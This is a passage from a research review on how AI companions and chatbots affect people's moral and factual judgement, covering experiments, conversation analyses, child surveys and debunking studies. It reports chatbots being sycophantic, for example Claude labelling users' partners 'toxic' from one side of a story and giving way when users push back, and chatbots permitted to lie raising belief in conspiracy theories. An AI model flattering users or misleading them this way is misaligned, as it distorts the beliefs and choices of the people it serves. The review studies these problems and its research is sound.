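In the third experiment, the chatbot told 663 people to choose the selfish option and gave them good reasons, ridiculous reasons or none. One of the ridiculous reasons was that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. People given no reasons moved about 7 points towards the selfish option, while those given ridiculous reasons moved about 7 points away from it. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal, so the result needs replicating.

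Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether moral advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five.

The laptop result may have another explanation. The researchers made the advice without reasons as long as the rest by restating the dilemma, including the two prices. The extra $100 is the main reason to sell online, so participants may have seen that reason anyway and weighed it themselves. The ridiculous reasons were also very easy to reject. A companion's bad reasons are more likely to sound like "you have to protect your peace", and the experiment didn't test whether people notice that such a reason is weak.

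Changing one's mind can also be a sign of responsibility. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT argued against the answers that 130 people in Japan had given to two dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. About a third reversed their answer in each dilemma (32% and 37%). People who had been less sure of their answer or found the question harder were more likely to reverse, which is how people should respond to a good argument. People who generally trusted AI were no more likely to reverse.

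But in the more upsetting dilemma, which involves pushing a man off a bridge, older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to give in to the argument. Perhaps they found it harder to assess and so accepted its conclusion. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing an argument, so some people might have changed their answers anyway.

### Verdicts and scripts in real conversations

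Outside experiments, people choose what to ask and often care a lot about the answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team used language models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

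The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of the three, on a scale from none to severe.

| Potential for distorted... | What happens in the conversation | Share of conversations with severe potential |
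|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI could leave the user with a false picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| Value judgements | The user hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether they are a good person | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |

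About one conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for false beliefs. These cases include the validation of delusions, but the classifiers also covered ordinary overconfidence. False beliefs about what other people think or feel were the most common kind.

The figures are much higher for the subjects people discuss with companions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. A case counts as moderate if, for example, the user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong.

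Some users asked Claude whether they were wrong, whether their partner loved them and what they should do. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In other conversations, it wrote romantic messages for users, with emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. When the potential for distorted value judgements was at least moderate, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves and rarely disputed it. So the main risk may be that people willingly hand over their judgement to the chatbot.

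Sharma and colleagues don't regard all deference as harmful. They define disempowerment by the user's own values, so someone with selfish values who gets selfish advice is not disempowered, but may still have poor moral judgement in the sense used here. They also distinguish disempowerment from losing a skill. Tom might send Anna a message that doesn't express what he thinks, even though he is still able to write one that does.

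The classifications are approximate. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model may have called a case severe that a person would call moderate.

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase.

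Users may have become more willing to hand over judgements, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models improve, for example, fewer users have a reason to report simple mistakes, so emotional conversations could make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they were no more common overall. The chat histories that Cheng and colleagues collected avoid part of this problem because they follow the same people over time. In those histories, people also asked for verdicts in a growing share of their personal questions.

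Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. They may like having someone decide for them, or the advice may often have been good. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. This is probably because people who don't know they were misled have no reason to complain, whereas signs of acting against one's values often include regret. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs.

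### When the user argues back

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) suggests that challenging an AI's advice, which might seem to protect users, can backfire. In a sample of conversations from March and April 2026, the company identified about 38,000, roughly 6% of the total, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 12% were about relationships.

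An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only one side, and sometimes helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Users also argued back more often about relationships (21% of conversations) than about other subjects (15% on average). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users argued back and in 9% of those where they didn't.

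Arguing back is normally part of taking responsibility because it tests whether the reasons are sound, but the test only works if the adviser yields to good arguments and not to persistence. Suppose the companion tells Tom that he owes his friend an apology, then agrees that he did nothing wrong when he objects that he was exhausted. Tom may feel that he has thought the matter through, but he has only learned that the companion gives way. The figures don't prove that arguing caused the sycophancy, since people may argue most when it is hardest for Claude to stay neutral, but Anthropic believes that the pressure contributes.

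### What happens after the chat

Researchers can't tell from a transcript alone whether a user has let a chatbot decide for them. Two people with identical transcripts could each ask whether their partner is selfish, be told that he is, and thank the chatbot. One lets the chatbot decide and leaves him that evening. The other thinks it over, decides that the chatbot hadn't understood, and asks him to do more of the cooking.

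Users sometimes return to a conversation and describe what they did. In about one in 2,100 conversations (0.048%), Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about one in 5,600 (0.018%), they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They found no clear case of a distorted value judgement. These rates are probably too low, because they include only people who noticed the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who has gradually adopted a companion's opinion of their partner would probably call it their own.

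Some of those who regretted a message the AI had written said things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things" (the researchers' quotations are illustrative, not word for word). Others said they should have listened to their own intuition. All of them had noticed that something went wrong, but someone who blames the AI for a message they chose to send hasn't taken full responsibility for it, while someone who wishes they had trusted themselves is starting to. These few remarks don't show how people usually respond when AI advice goes badly, and people also blame their friends for bad advice.

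Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. Others may have had such support without mentioning it.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied what people do with AI advice in a randomised trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). According to Akbulut and colleagues, participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues report that the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

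So people do act on AI advice, at least by their own account, but they can follow advice without deferring to it. Tom might apologise because the companion told him to, or because it reminded him of a promise he already knew he had broken, and he would report following its advice in both cases. The lack of a benefit to well-being also doesn't show that the advice was bad, because Tom's friend may gain most from the apology, and a survey of Tom's well-being wouldn't measure that.

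## Are children and adolescents affected differently?

There are good reasons to suspect that AI companions affect children's judgement more than adults', but researchers have hardly tested this. Surveys of minors mostly measure how often they use AI and how they feel, and the most detailed comparison of age groups used simulated children. In the United States, about a third of 9-to-17-year-olds have talked to an AI about their feelings or problems, but about one in 25 does so every day.

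### How many minors confide in a chatbot?

Published figures for how many teenagers use AI companions range from 12% to 72%, largely because the surveys ask about different things. The 72% comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which reports a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children's online safety. The survey counted anyone who had used a companion even once. The 12% comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025.

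Two newer surveys fall in between. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children and has the most detailed questions. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a national study that also includes young adults.

| Survey | Who was counted | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Teenagers | Had used AI companions at least once | 72% |
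| Common Sense Media, 2026 | AI users aged 9 to 17 | Had ever used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | 37% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | AI users aged 9 to 17 | Did so every day | 5% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | Everyone aged 9 to 17 | Would go to a chatbot first about feelings or problems | 5% |
| HealthDay, 2026 | Ages 12 to 21 | Had used chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
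| McClain and colleagues, 2025 | Ages 13 to 17 | Had ever used chatbots for casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues, 2025 | Ages 13 to 17 | Had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |

The 37% is a share of children who use AI. As a share of all children, it is about 32%, and daily use is about 4%. A child might also tell a chatbot about a bad day without thinking of it as getting emotional support, which may explain part of the gap between the 2026 survey and Pew's. Some of the gap may be real growth, since the figure HealthDay reports was 13% a year earlier.

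Small changes in wording also matter in news reports. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) quotes a news story that first says 33% of them "had an AI companion" and later says 33% had used AI as a companion. The first wording suggests an ongoing relationship, but the second could include people who used AI this way only once.

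The best measure of reliance is probably the question "who would you ask or chat with first?" For feelings or personal problems, 56% of the children in the 2026 survey chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Lonely and unhappy children were more likely to choose a chatbot. It was the choice of 14% of those who often felt lonely and 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10.

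Teenagers don't seem to confide in chatbots more than young adults do. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a higher share than the 12% of teenagers who said the same a few months earlier. If companions are riskier for minors, that is more likely because of what minors have yet to learn than because they use companions more.

### Learning from people who disagree

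Tom had been through many years of quarrels before he first asked a companion who was in the wrong. Suppose his twelve-year-old niece, Ruth, repeats a secret that her friend Priya told her, and Priya stops sitting with her at lunch. Ruth assumes that Priya is angry about the secret. When they finally talk, Priya says that she minded the secret less than hearing Ruth laugh about it. Ruth learns that she misjudged what Priya was feeling, which only Priya could have told her. She also has to find a way to make up with Priya, whom she will see in maths tomorrow.

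Developmental arguments against companions rest on experiences like this. In *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, Çeri and Yılmaz (2026) argue that children practise reading social cues, negotiating between points of view and managing their emotions by dealing with people, who are unpredictable. If AI replaces some of this contact, children get less practice. A companion that agreed with Ruth about Priya would also leave her first guess uncorrected. Ruth might never acquire a skill that an adult in her position would already have, though the adult's could weaken without practice.

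Adolescents may also find an AI's agreement especially attractive. Fu and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, draw on the psychologist Erik Erikson's view that the main task of adolescence is to work out who one is. During this process, teenagers strongly want others to see and accept them, and an AI can respond to them without a parent's expectations. They cite a figure that 13.5% of young internet users in China prefer confiding in AI to confiding in their parents. Fu and Zhao call the bond with an AI psychologically real but ethically asymmetric, because the AI only simulates care.

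Describing the appeal of AI companions, a teenager named Nair told CBS News, "When you're talking to AI, you are always right." Nair became wary after a friend had an AI companion write the text message that ended his two-year relationship. The friend had previously relied on the companion for heart-to-heart conversations with his girlfriend.

Children know less than adults, so they may have less to check a chatbot's claims against. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, only 35% rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. The researchers counted rejection as the correct answer, but this is a crude test because AI often can tell the difference, and a child who accepts the statement may still doubt a particular answer. Secrecy may be a bigger problem. HealthDay reports that 63% of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody, so no one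 else could notice if the advice was bad.

As with adults, companions reduce children's practice with other people only if they replace time spent with them, and children are less able to avoid people because they have to go to school. In Gallup's survey, about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. The developmental argument is therefore strongest for children who have already withdrawn from others. It does not show whether someone who misses this practice at twelve can catch up at twenty.

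### A simulated month with a companion

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, used simulated users to test how chatbots treat people of different ages without exposing any children to them. They assessed six areas of risk, such as emotional dependence and trust in the AI, in each of four age groups. For each of the 24 combinations of age group and risk, they created three users, one each with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability. Six language models each talked to all 72 users for 30 simulated days.

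1. One language model drafted three possible scenes for the day, such as a quarrel with a parent, and a partly random procedure chose one.

2. Another model played the user. It received memories of earlier days and an inner monologue based on numerical scores for traits such as separation anxiety.

3. The chatbot under test talked with this user for up to seven turns.

4. A further model decided how the conversation had affected the user and adjusted each trait by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

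GPT-4.1 then scored the chatbot's replies from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent). For example, if a small child offers the chatbot a hamburger, thanking the child and calling the hamburger delicious scores 1, while gently explaining that chatbots run on electricity scores 3. When a day scored 0 or 1, GPT-4.1 also checked for earlier replies that might have led to the problem and took a point off the scores for those days.

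The chatbots scored worst on trust (2.64 on average) and emotional dependence (2.78). They did better on explicit rules, such as stopping a child from hurting someone. Their lowest scores for any single risk were for encouraging young adults to be independent (1.92) and to have contact with other people (2.06). With the youngest children, they were weakest at discouraging the child from treating them as an authority (2.24). All six chatbots handled questions of intimacy worse with moderately vulnerable teenagers than with highly vulnerable ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that chatbots respond to obvious distress but miss a user who tests boundaries gradually.

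Overall, young adults got the least safe replies and young children the next least safe. But more than age differed between the groups.

| Simulated age | Product the chatbot played | Model that played the user | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Bobo, a companion for children | GPT-4o | 2.91 |
| 7 to 13 | Tutor Book, a study helper | Qwen-Max | 3.17 |
| 14 to 18 | Sister Lucy, an emotional confidante | Llama 4 Maverick | 3.17 |
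| 19 to 29 | Mingfei, a very humanlike companion | GPT-4o | 2.64 |

GPT-4o played the user in the two lowest-scoring groups. Shen and colleagues chose it because it seemed the most convincing at those ages, but it may also have been better at drawing out bad replies. The humanlike Mingfei may have been more likely than a study helper to encourage dependence, whatever the user's age. The risks scored also differed between age groups. The simulation therefore can't show which age group is most at risk.

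Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overestimate safety, but their evidence for this is weak. They measured the share of simulated relationships whose average score so far was at least as high as their first-day score. By day 30 this share was about 47%. However, it starts at 100% by definition, and it could fall to around half even if the chatbots behaved just as well at the end as at the start. If scores vary from day to day with no trend, roughly half of the relationships will start above their usual level, and their averages will probably end up below their first-day scores. Comparing the average score across relationships on the first and last days would be a better test.

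The finding that risk builds up most in adolescence has the same problem. On a 100-point summary of this measure, adolescents scored 51.3 and the other groups scored between 54.5 and 56.1. This difference is small, and each condition was run only once.

Even a flawless simulation of this kind couldn't establish harm to real children. The scores measure the quality of the chatbot's replies, and three experts who rated 100 of the simulated days agreed with the judge fairly well. But Shen and colleagues didn't check whether children who receive low-scoring replies become more dependent or more gullible. When a simulated child became more anxious, a language model had generated that reaction. A real child might get bored after a few days, or a sibling might see the conversation and laugh at it. Shen and colleagues present the method as a way to audit products, and it suits that purpose because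 a company could use it to find and fix bad replies before any child saw them.

### What researchers have measured in real minors

Surveys of children link AI use to more loneliness and less happiness. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness 7.9 out of 10 on average, while children who never used AI rated theirs 8.5. These figures cover every kind of AI, including homework help and search summaries, so we can learn little from them about companions.

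A survey by the Jed Foundation, an American mental health charity, asked more directly about emotional use. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that students who used AI when in distress had worse mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Like single surveys of adults, this one can't show whether the AI use or the poor mental health came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist who was not involved, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest each may affect the other. The sample of about 5,500 students was large, but according to the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, which may not be typical.

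None of these surveys followed the same children over time, or tested their moral reasoning or ability to see another person's side. The question about AI and truth came closest to testing whether children trust the right sources. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new children each time, which will show how habits change across the country but not how any one child changes. The three-week trial of agreeable chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues recruited only adults. Even with teenagers, three weeks would be far too short to show an effect on skills that take years to develop.

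There is even less evidence on very young children. Çeri and Yılmaz's review is about children up to the age of five, but they acknowledge that the learning benefits they describe come from studies of secondary school and university students. For social development, they rely partly on research with primary school children and with preteens at an outdoor camp.

### Practice for shy teenagers

A companion might also give some young people practice that they wouldn't otherwise get. If Ruth is too shy to speak to Priya, she learns nothing from the quarrel. Rehearsing an apology with a chatbot might give her the courage to apologize to Priya.

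In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 40% of children who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it. The figure was 47% among those who found it hard to make friends and 37% among those who didn't, so the children who most need practice are somewhat more likely to seek it. The survey can't show whether the practice helped.

The most detailed accounts come from slightly older users. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who had had a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Participants said the relationship had taught them social skills and made them more confident about waiting for a partner who would treat them well. But they also described it as a drug they couldn't quit, and said it had left them less interested in romance with people. Four of the 16 suggested that their companion might one day go beyond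 the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. These findings are mostly self-reported, with no comparison group, and people can feel more socially skilled without being so.

The research company Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Of those who had used AI for their mental health, 65% said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that short-term relief was common but did not reliably lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or bad experiences were more common when AI replaced other care than when it was part of wider support, though people with no other care may also have been worse off to begin with.

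Çeri and Yılmaz suggest that AI is more likely to support social learning than to replace it when sessions are short and have a goal, an adult helps direct them, the AI behaves predictably, and the practice leads back to other people. They base this partly on research in which structured sessions with social robots helped some autistic children engage socially. Ruth's school counsellor could meet these conditions by having a chatbot play a hurt friend, letting Ruth try a few apologies, and then sending her to find Priya. If Ruth practises alone at night with a companion that forgives her at the first attempt, she may be less prepared for Priya, who might not forgive her so quickly.

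## Can a companion improve a person's judgement?

Chatbots can correct false beliefs, and some corrections have lasted for two months. Improving someone's judgement is harder, because the person has to do better on new questions without the chatbot. The few studies that tested this found mixed results at best, and none used a companion. Philosophers have proposed an AI moral adviser that asks questions instead of giving verdicts, but the case for it is still mostly theoretical.

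### Telling a correction from an improvement

Suppose Tom is certain that his friend's two-word reply means she is furious. His companion points out that people send short messages for many reasons, and he rightly becomes less sure. A month later, his brother cancels lunch with a curt text, and Tom has no companion to ask. If he immediately decides that his brother is angry, the companion corrected his belief about his friend's message but didn't teach him to interpret messages better in general.

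Researchers test whether a companion has improved a person's judgement in the same way they test for a loss. They take the AI away, give the person new cases later, and compare the results with those of people who didn't use it. They wait because people may still have the chatbot's arguments in mind straight after a conversation, and they use new cases because people may remember the answers to old ones.

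How a study scores judgement also matters. Someone who calls every news story fake will catch all the fakes but also reject every true story, so researchers often measure discernment, or how well a person tells true claims from false ones.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that an AI can correct false beliefs. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons with evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

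*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern about it, but the main finding still looks sound. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

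Similar conversations have weakened more specific beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction in those beliefs.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why the method works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

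| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gave shorter replies | 13.8 |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single tailored message and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The evidence seems to matter much more than the dialogue. Even so, only 23% of the people who at first thought their theory was probably true came to think it was probably false.

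A study that Brewminate republished found that conspiracy beliefs softened after people reflected on them, with or without a chatbot. Reflection can't explain much of the effect in *Just the Facts*, though, because the control group also described their beliefs and gave reasons for them.

None of this is easy to apply to Tom's question, because no published evidence can show what his friend felt. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel. It tested the method within days of two attacks, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than a list of known facts did.

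Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so in conversations about the shooting, the AI relied less on evidence than it had with older theories and more on pointing out how much was still uncertain. A companion could do the same for Tom by reminding him that neither of them knows why his friend wrote so little. But the researchers didn't vary this strategy at random, so they can't say how much it contributed.

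### The same method can mislead

People use good epistemic judgement when they change their minds in response to good evidence, but *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about whether they can tell good evidence from bad. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the chatbot to lie. The chatbot could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people rated the version that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative.

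Arguing against a conspiracy theory did, however, produce more of the largest changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the harm done by promoting one. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

The results suggest that these conversations improve people's beliefs only when the chatbot is accurate. Better judgement would make someone harder to mislead as well as easier to correct. A companion that has heard only Tom's side may also mislead him without lying.

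### New claims, without the chatbot

The experiments after the two attacks partly tested whether people judged later claims differently. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second man was charged with trying to kill him. Among 270 returning participants who had believed a conspiracy theory about the first attempt, those who had discussed it with the AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people.

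A month after the Kirk experiment, 872 participants returned to answer questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had made no detectable difference to their beliefs about the shooting. Participants who had had that conversation agreed slightly less with other popular conspiracy theories, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

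These follow-ups measured how strongly people believed in conspiracies, not whether they could tell real ones from false ones. One statement used in the measure was that governments conceal their part in harming their own citizens, which has sometimes been true. A person who had become less suspicious of everything would therefore have seemed to improve.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, measured discernment directly in a trial of about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The trial used real photographs with false captions. For example, a photograph of Singapore's president with Ukraine's was captioned as showing a visiting prime minister of New Zealand.

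Some participants got no correction, some got links to sources, and some got a written explanation. The rest talked to a chatbot that took them through five steps. It asked whether the picture and the evidence fitted the caption, where the claim came from and what else was known about it. It gave a verdict only after summing up.

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group had slightly better discernment than the group without a correction (*d* = 0.10), while the links and the explanation made no clear difference. All three corrections made people a little less willing to share false claims. A week later, when people judged claims without help, the chatbot group's advantage had disappeared.

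Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have left people worse off. The chatbot group's score fell over the week by 0.10 points on a five-point scale compared with the group that got no correction, though this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). But the chatbot had initially put people about 0.07 points ahead, so a fall of that size would leave the two groups roughly level. Some analyses found larger declines in India and Singapore, and in India the decline appeared even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. The American results showed no consistent pattern, and a statistical test found no reliable difference between the countries.

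One conversation taught people no lasting skill that the trial could detect. That is a weak test of teaching, since few people learn a method from one lesson. Some participants also may not have been trying to learn it. Few wrote a substantive reply to the chatbot's summary, and most of those who did accepted its verdict, including one who wrote, "I will accept this as fact."

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items fell by 15 points from the first session to the last, mostly because they missed more fakes.

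That drop may reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot. The items people judged at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since they last used it. Accuracy on these items was 7 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the margin of error ran from a 15-point fall to a 2-point rise. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show how people would have done without it. The study found no sign of improvement and only weak evidence of lasting harm.

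Rani and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes before they consulted it, while people whose chatbot gave the answer at the start were worse. They suggest that questions may help people learn. However, the chatbot saw each person's first answer before it replied, and it had instructions to persuade people who were wrong. People who were already good at spotting fakes would therefore have had different conversations from the start.

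### Searching, chatting and spotting bad arguments

Chatbots might also weaken people's reasoning by giving them ready-made summaries. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) expected this effect in *Search or Chat?*, a study in which 194 people researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Half used a search engine and half used a chatbot. Participants then listed arguments on both sides and explained their own view.

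The search and chatbot groups did about equally well. Their explanations scored 2.85 out of 4 for critical reasoning after searching and 2.82 after chatting, and they listed about the same number of new arguments. The chatbot users spent almost 50% longer on the task. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference. It also tested people immediately, on the topic they had just read about, so it can't show whether either tool affected their reasoning in general.

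Teaching people how arguments go wrong is a more direct way to build the skill. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a tutor called LFTutor to do this. It divides an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and the assumption that connects the two. Tom might claim that his friend is being unfair, on the grounds that she wrote only two words. His unstated assumption is that a fair person would have written more.

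If the student's argument is missing evidence or an assumption, the tutor asks for it. If the argument is complete but flawed, the tutor argues against it. The tutor also keeps a list of its disagreements with the student and asks for a new argument when the student repeats an old one. This could help keep chatbots from giving in to persistent users.

Ordinary models were poor at this kind of teaching. When the researchers had GPT-4o play both tutor and student, 53% of the dialogues contained no explicit challenge to the student's argument. LFTutor did better on the researchers' measures, both with simulated students and in ratings from 20 people who tried it. But those measures assessed the quality of its teaching, and the researchers didn't test whether people could spot fallacies a week later.

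### A moral adviser that asks questions

Some philosophers hope that AI could improve people morally. In *Moral Enhancement and Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen imagine a system that learns a person's values and advises them accordingly. If Tom told it that he cared about keeping promises and then broke one, it would tell him to apologise. This might help him live up to his values, but it wouldn't give him much reason to examine them.

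Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose an alternative in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). Their assistant would question people, as Socrates did, to help them reason their way to their own conclusions. It might ask Tom what he means by "unfair", whether his conclusion follows from what he has said, and whether tiredness is affecting his view. It could also supply relevant facts and help him plan how to act on his decision.

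If this worked, Tom would understand why he owed his friend an apology, and could recognise a similar obligation to his brother. The proposal therefore answers part of Alison Hills's objection to taking moral conclusions on trust.

One difficulty is that somebody has to choose the questions. "What did you promise her?" directs Tom's attention to duty, "Did your absence spoil the evening?" directs it to consequences, and "Are you being too hard on yourself?" encourages him to excuse himself. Although none of these is a verdict, an adviser that always asked the last one would probably lead many people to think they had done nothing wrong. Richter similarly objects that the designers of systems that apply moral rules have to decide in advance which principle takes priority, and that users can't debate the reasons with the system.

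Human teachers choose their questions too, and Tom can reject the assumption behind a question if he notices it. An adviser could make that easier by explaining why it asked and drawing its questions from more than one moral tradition. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the designers would still choose the traditions.

Users might also come to depend on the companion's questions. A Socratic adviser leaves the conclusion to Tom, but it takes over noticing what he has overlooked. After a year of good questions, he might answer "What was the evening like for her?" very well but never think to ask it himself.

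Jaidka and colleagues propose a remedy for fact-checking chatbots that could apply here. The chatbot would demonstrate the whole method once, then omit more steps each time and ask the user to supply them. In Tom's first quarrel, the companion might ask about his promise, his friend's evening and his own tiredness. By the fifth quarrel, it might only ask what he had left out. People teach many other skills in a similar way, but the method needs testing on moral questions.

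### Combining warmth with challenge

A companion would have to be kind enough for people to keep talking to it and honest enough to be useful. The experiments suggest that a chatbot can be both, at least for one conversation. Cheng and colleagues tested a critical chatbot that was polite and empathic, and it left people more willing to make amends than the agreeable one did.

However, warmth may not add much to a correction. In *Just the Facts*, larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument, not with attempts to build rapport. Presenting the conversation as a debate didn't detectably weaken the correction's effect, though the experiment could only have detected a large difference. It also didn't test a hostile chatbot, because the AI had the same instructions as in the standard version. In the election study, arguments that appealed to people's values worked about as well as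 arguments based on information.

A friendly manner can also make people less careful. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more if it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the information helped restore some scepticism. So warmth might make Tom more willing to accept a bad excuse from his companion, as well as a fair criticism.

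All these findings about correction and skill come from chatbots that researchers set up for a particular task, and most participants used them only once. Even the challenging AI in the three-week trial was new to its users, and the trial didn't test how well they judged new cases without it. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might take a hard question from it more seriously than one from an unfamiliar chatbot. But they might also feel betrayed and look for a companion that doesn't ask such questions, since many people prefer one that agrees with them.

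## Why do companions agree with users, and what can design or law change?

Companions agree with users partly because people reward agreement, both when they rate a model's answers during training and when they decide which chatbot to keep using. Training a model to be warm and giving it a memory of the user also tend to make it agree more. Developers can reduce sycophancy, and some newer models score much better on tests for it, but nobody has shown that this protects users' judgement over months of use. The main laws on companions deal mostly with suicide risk, minors and disclosure.

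### From a slight preference to a strong habit

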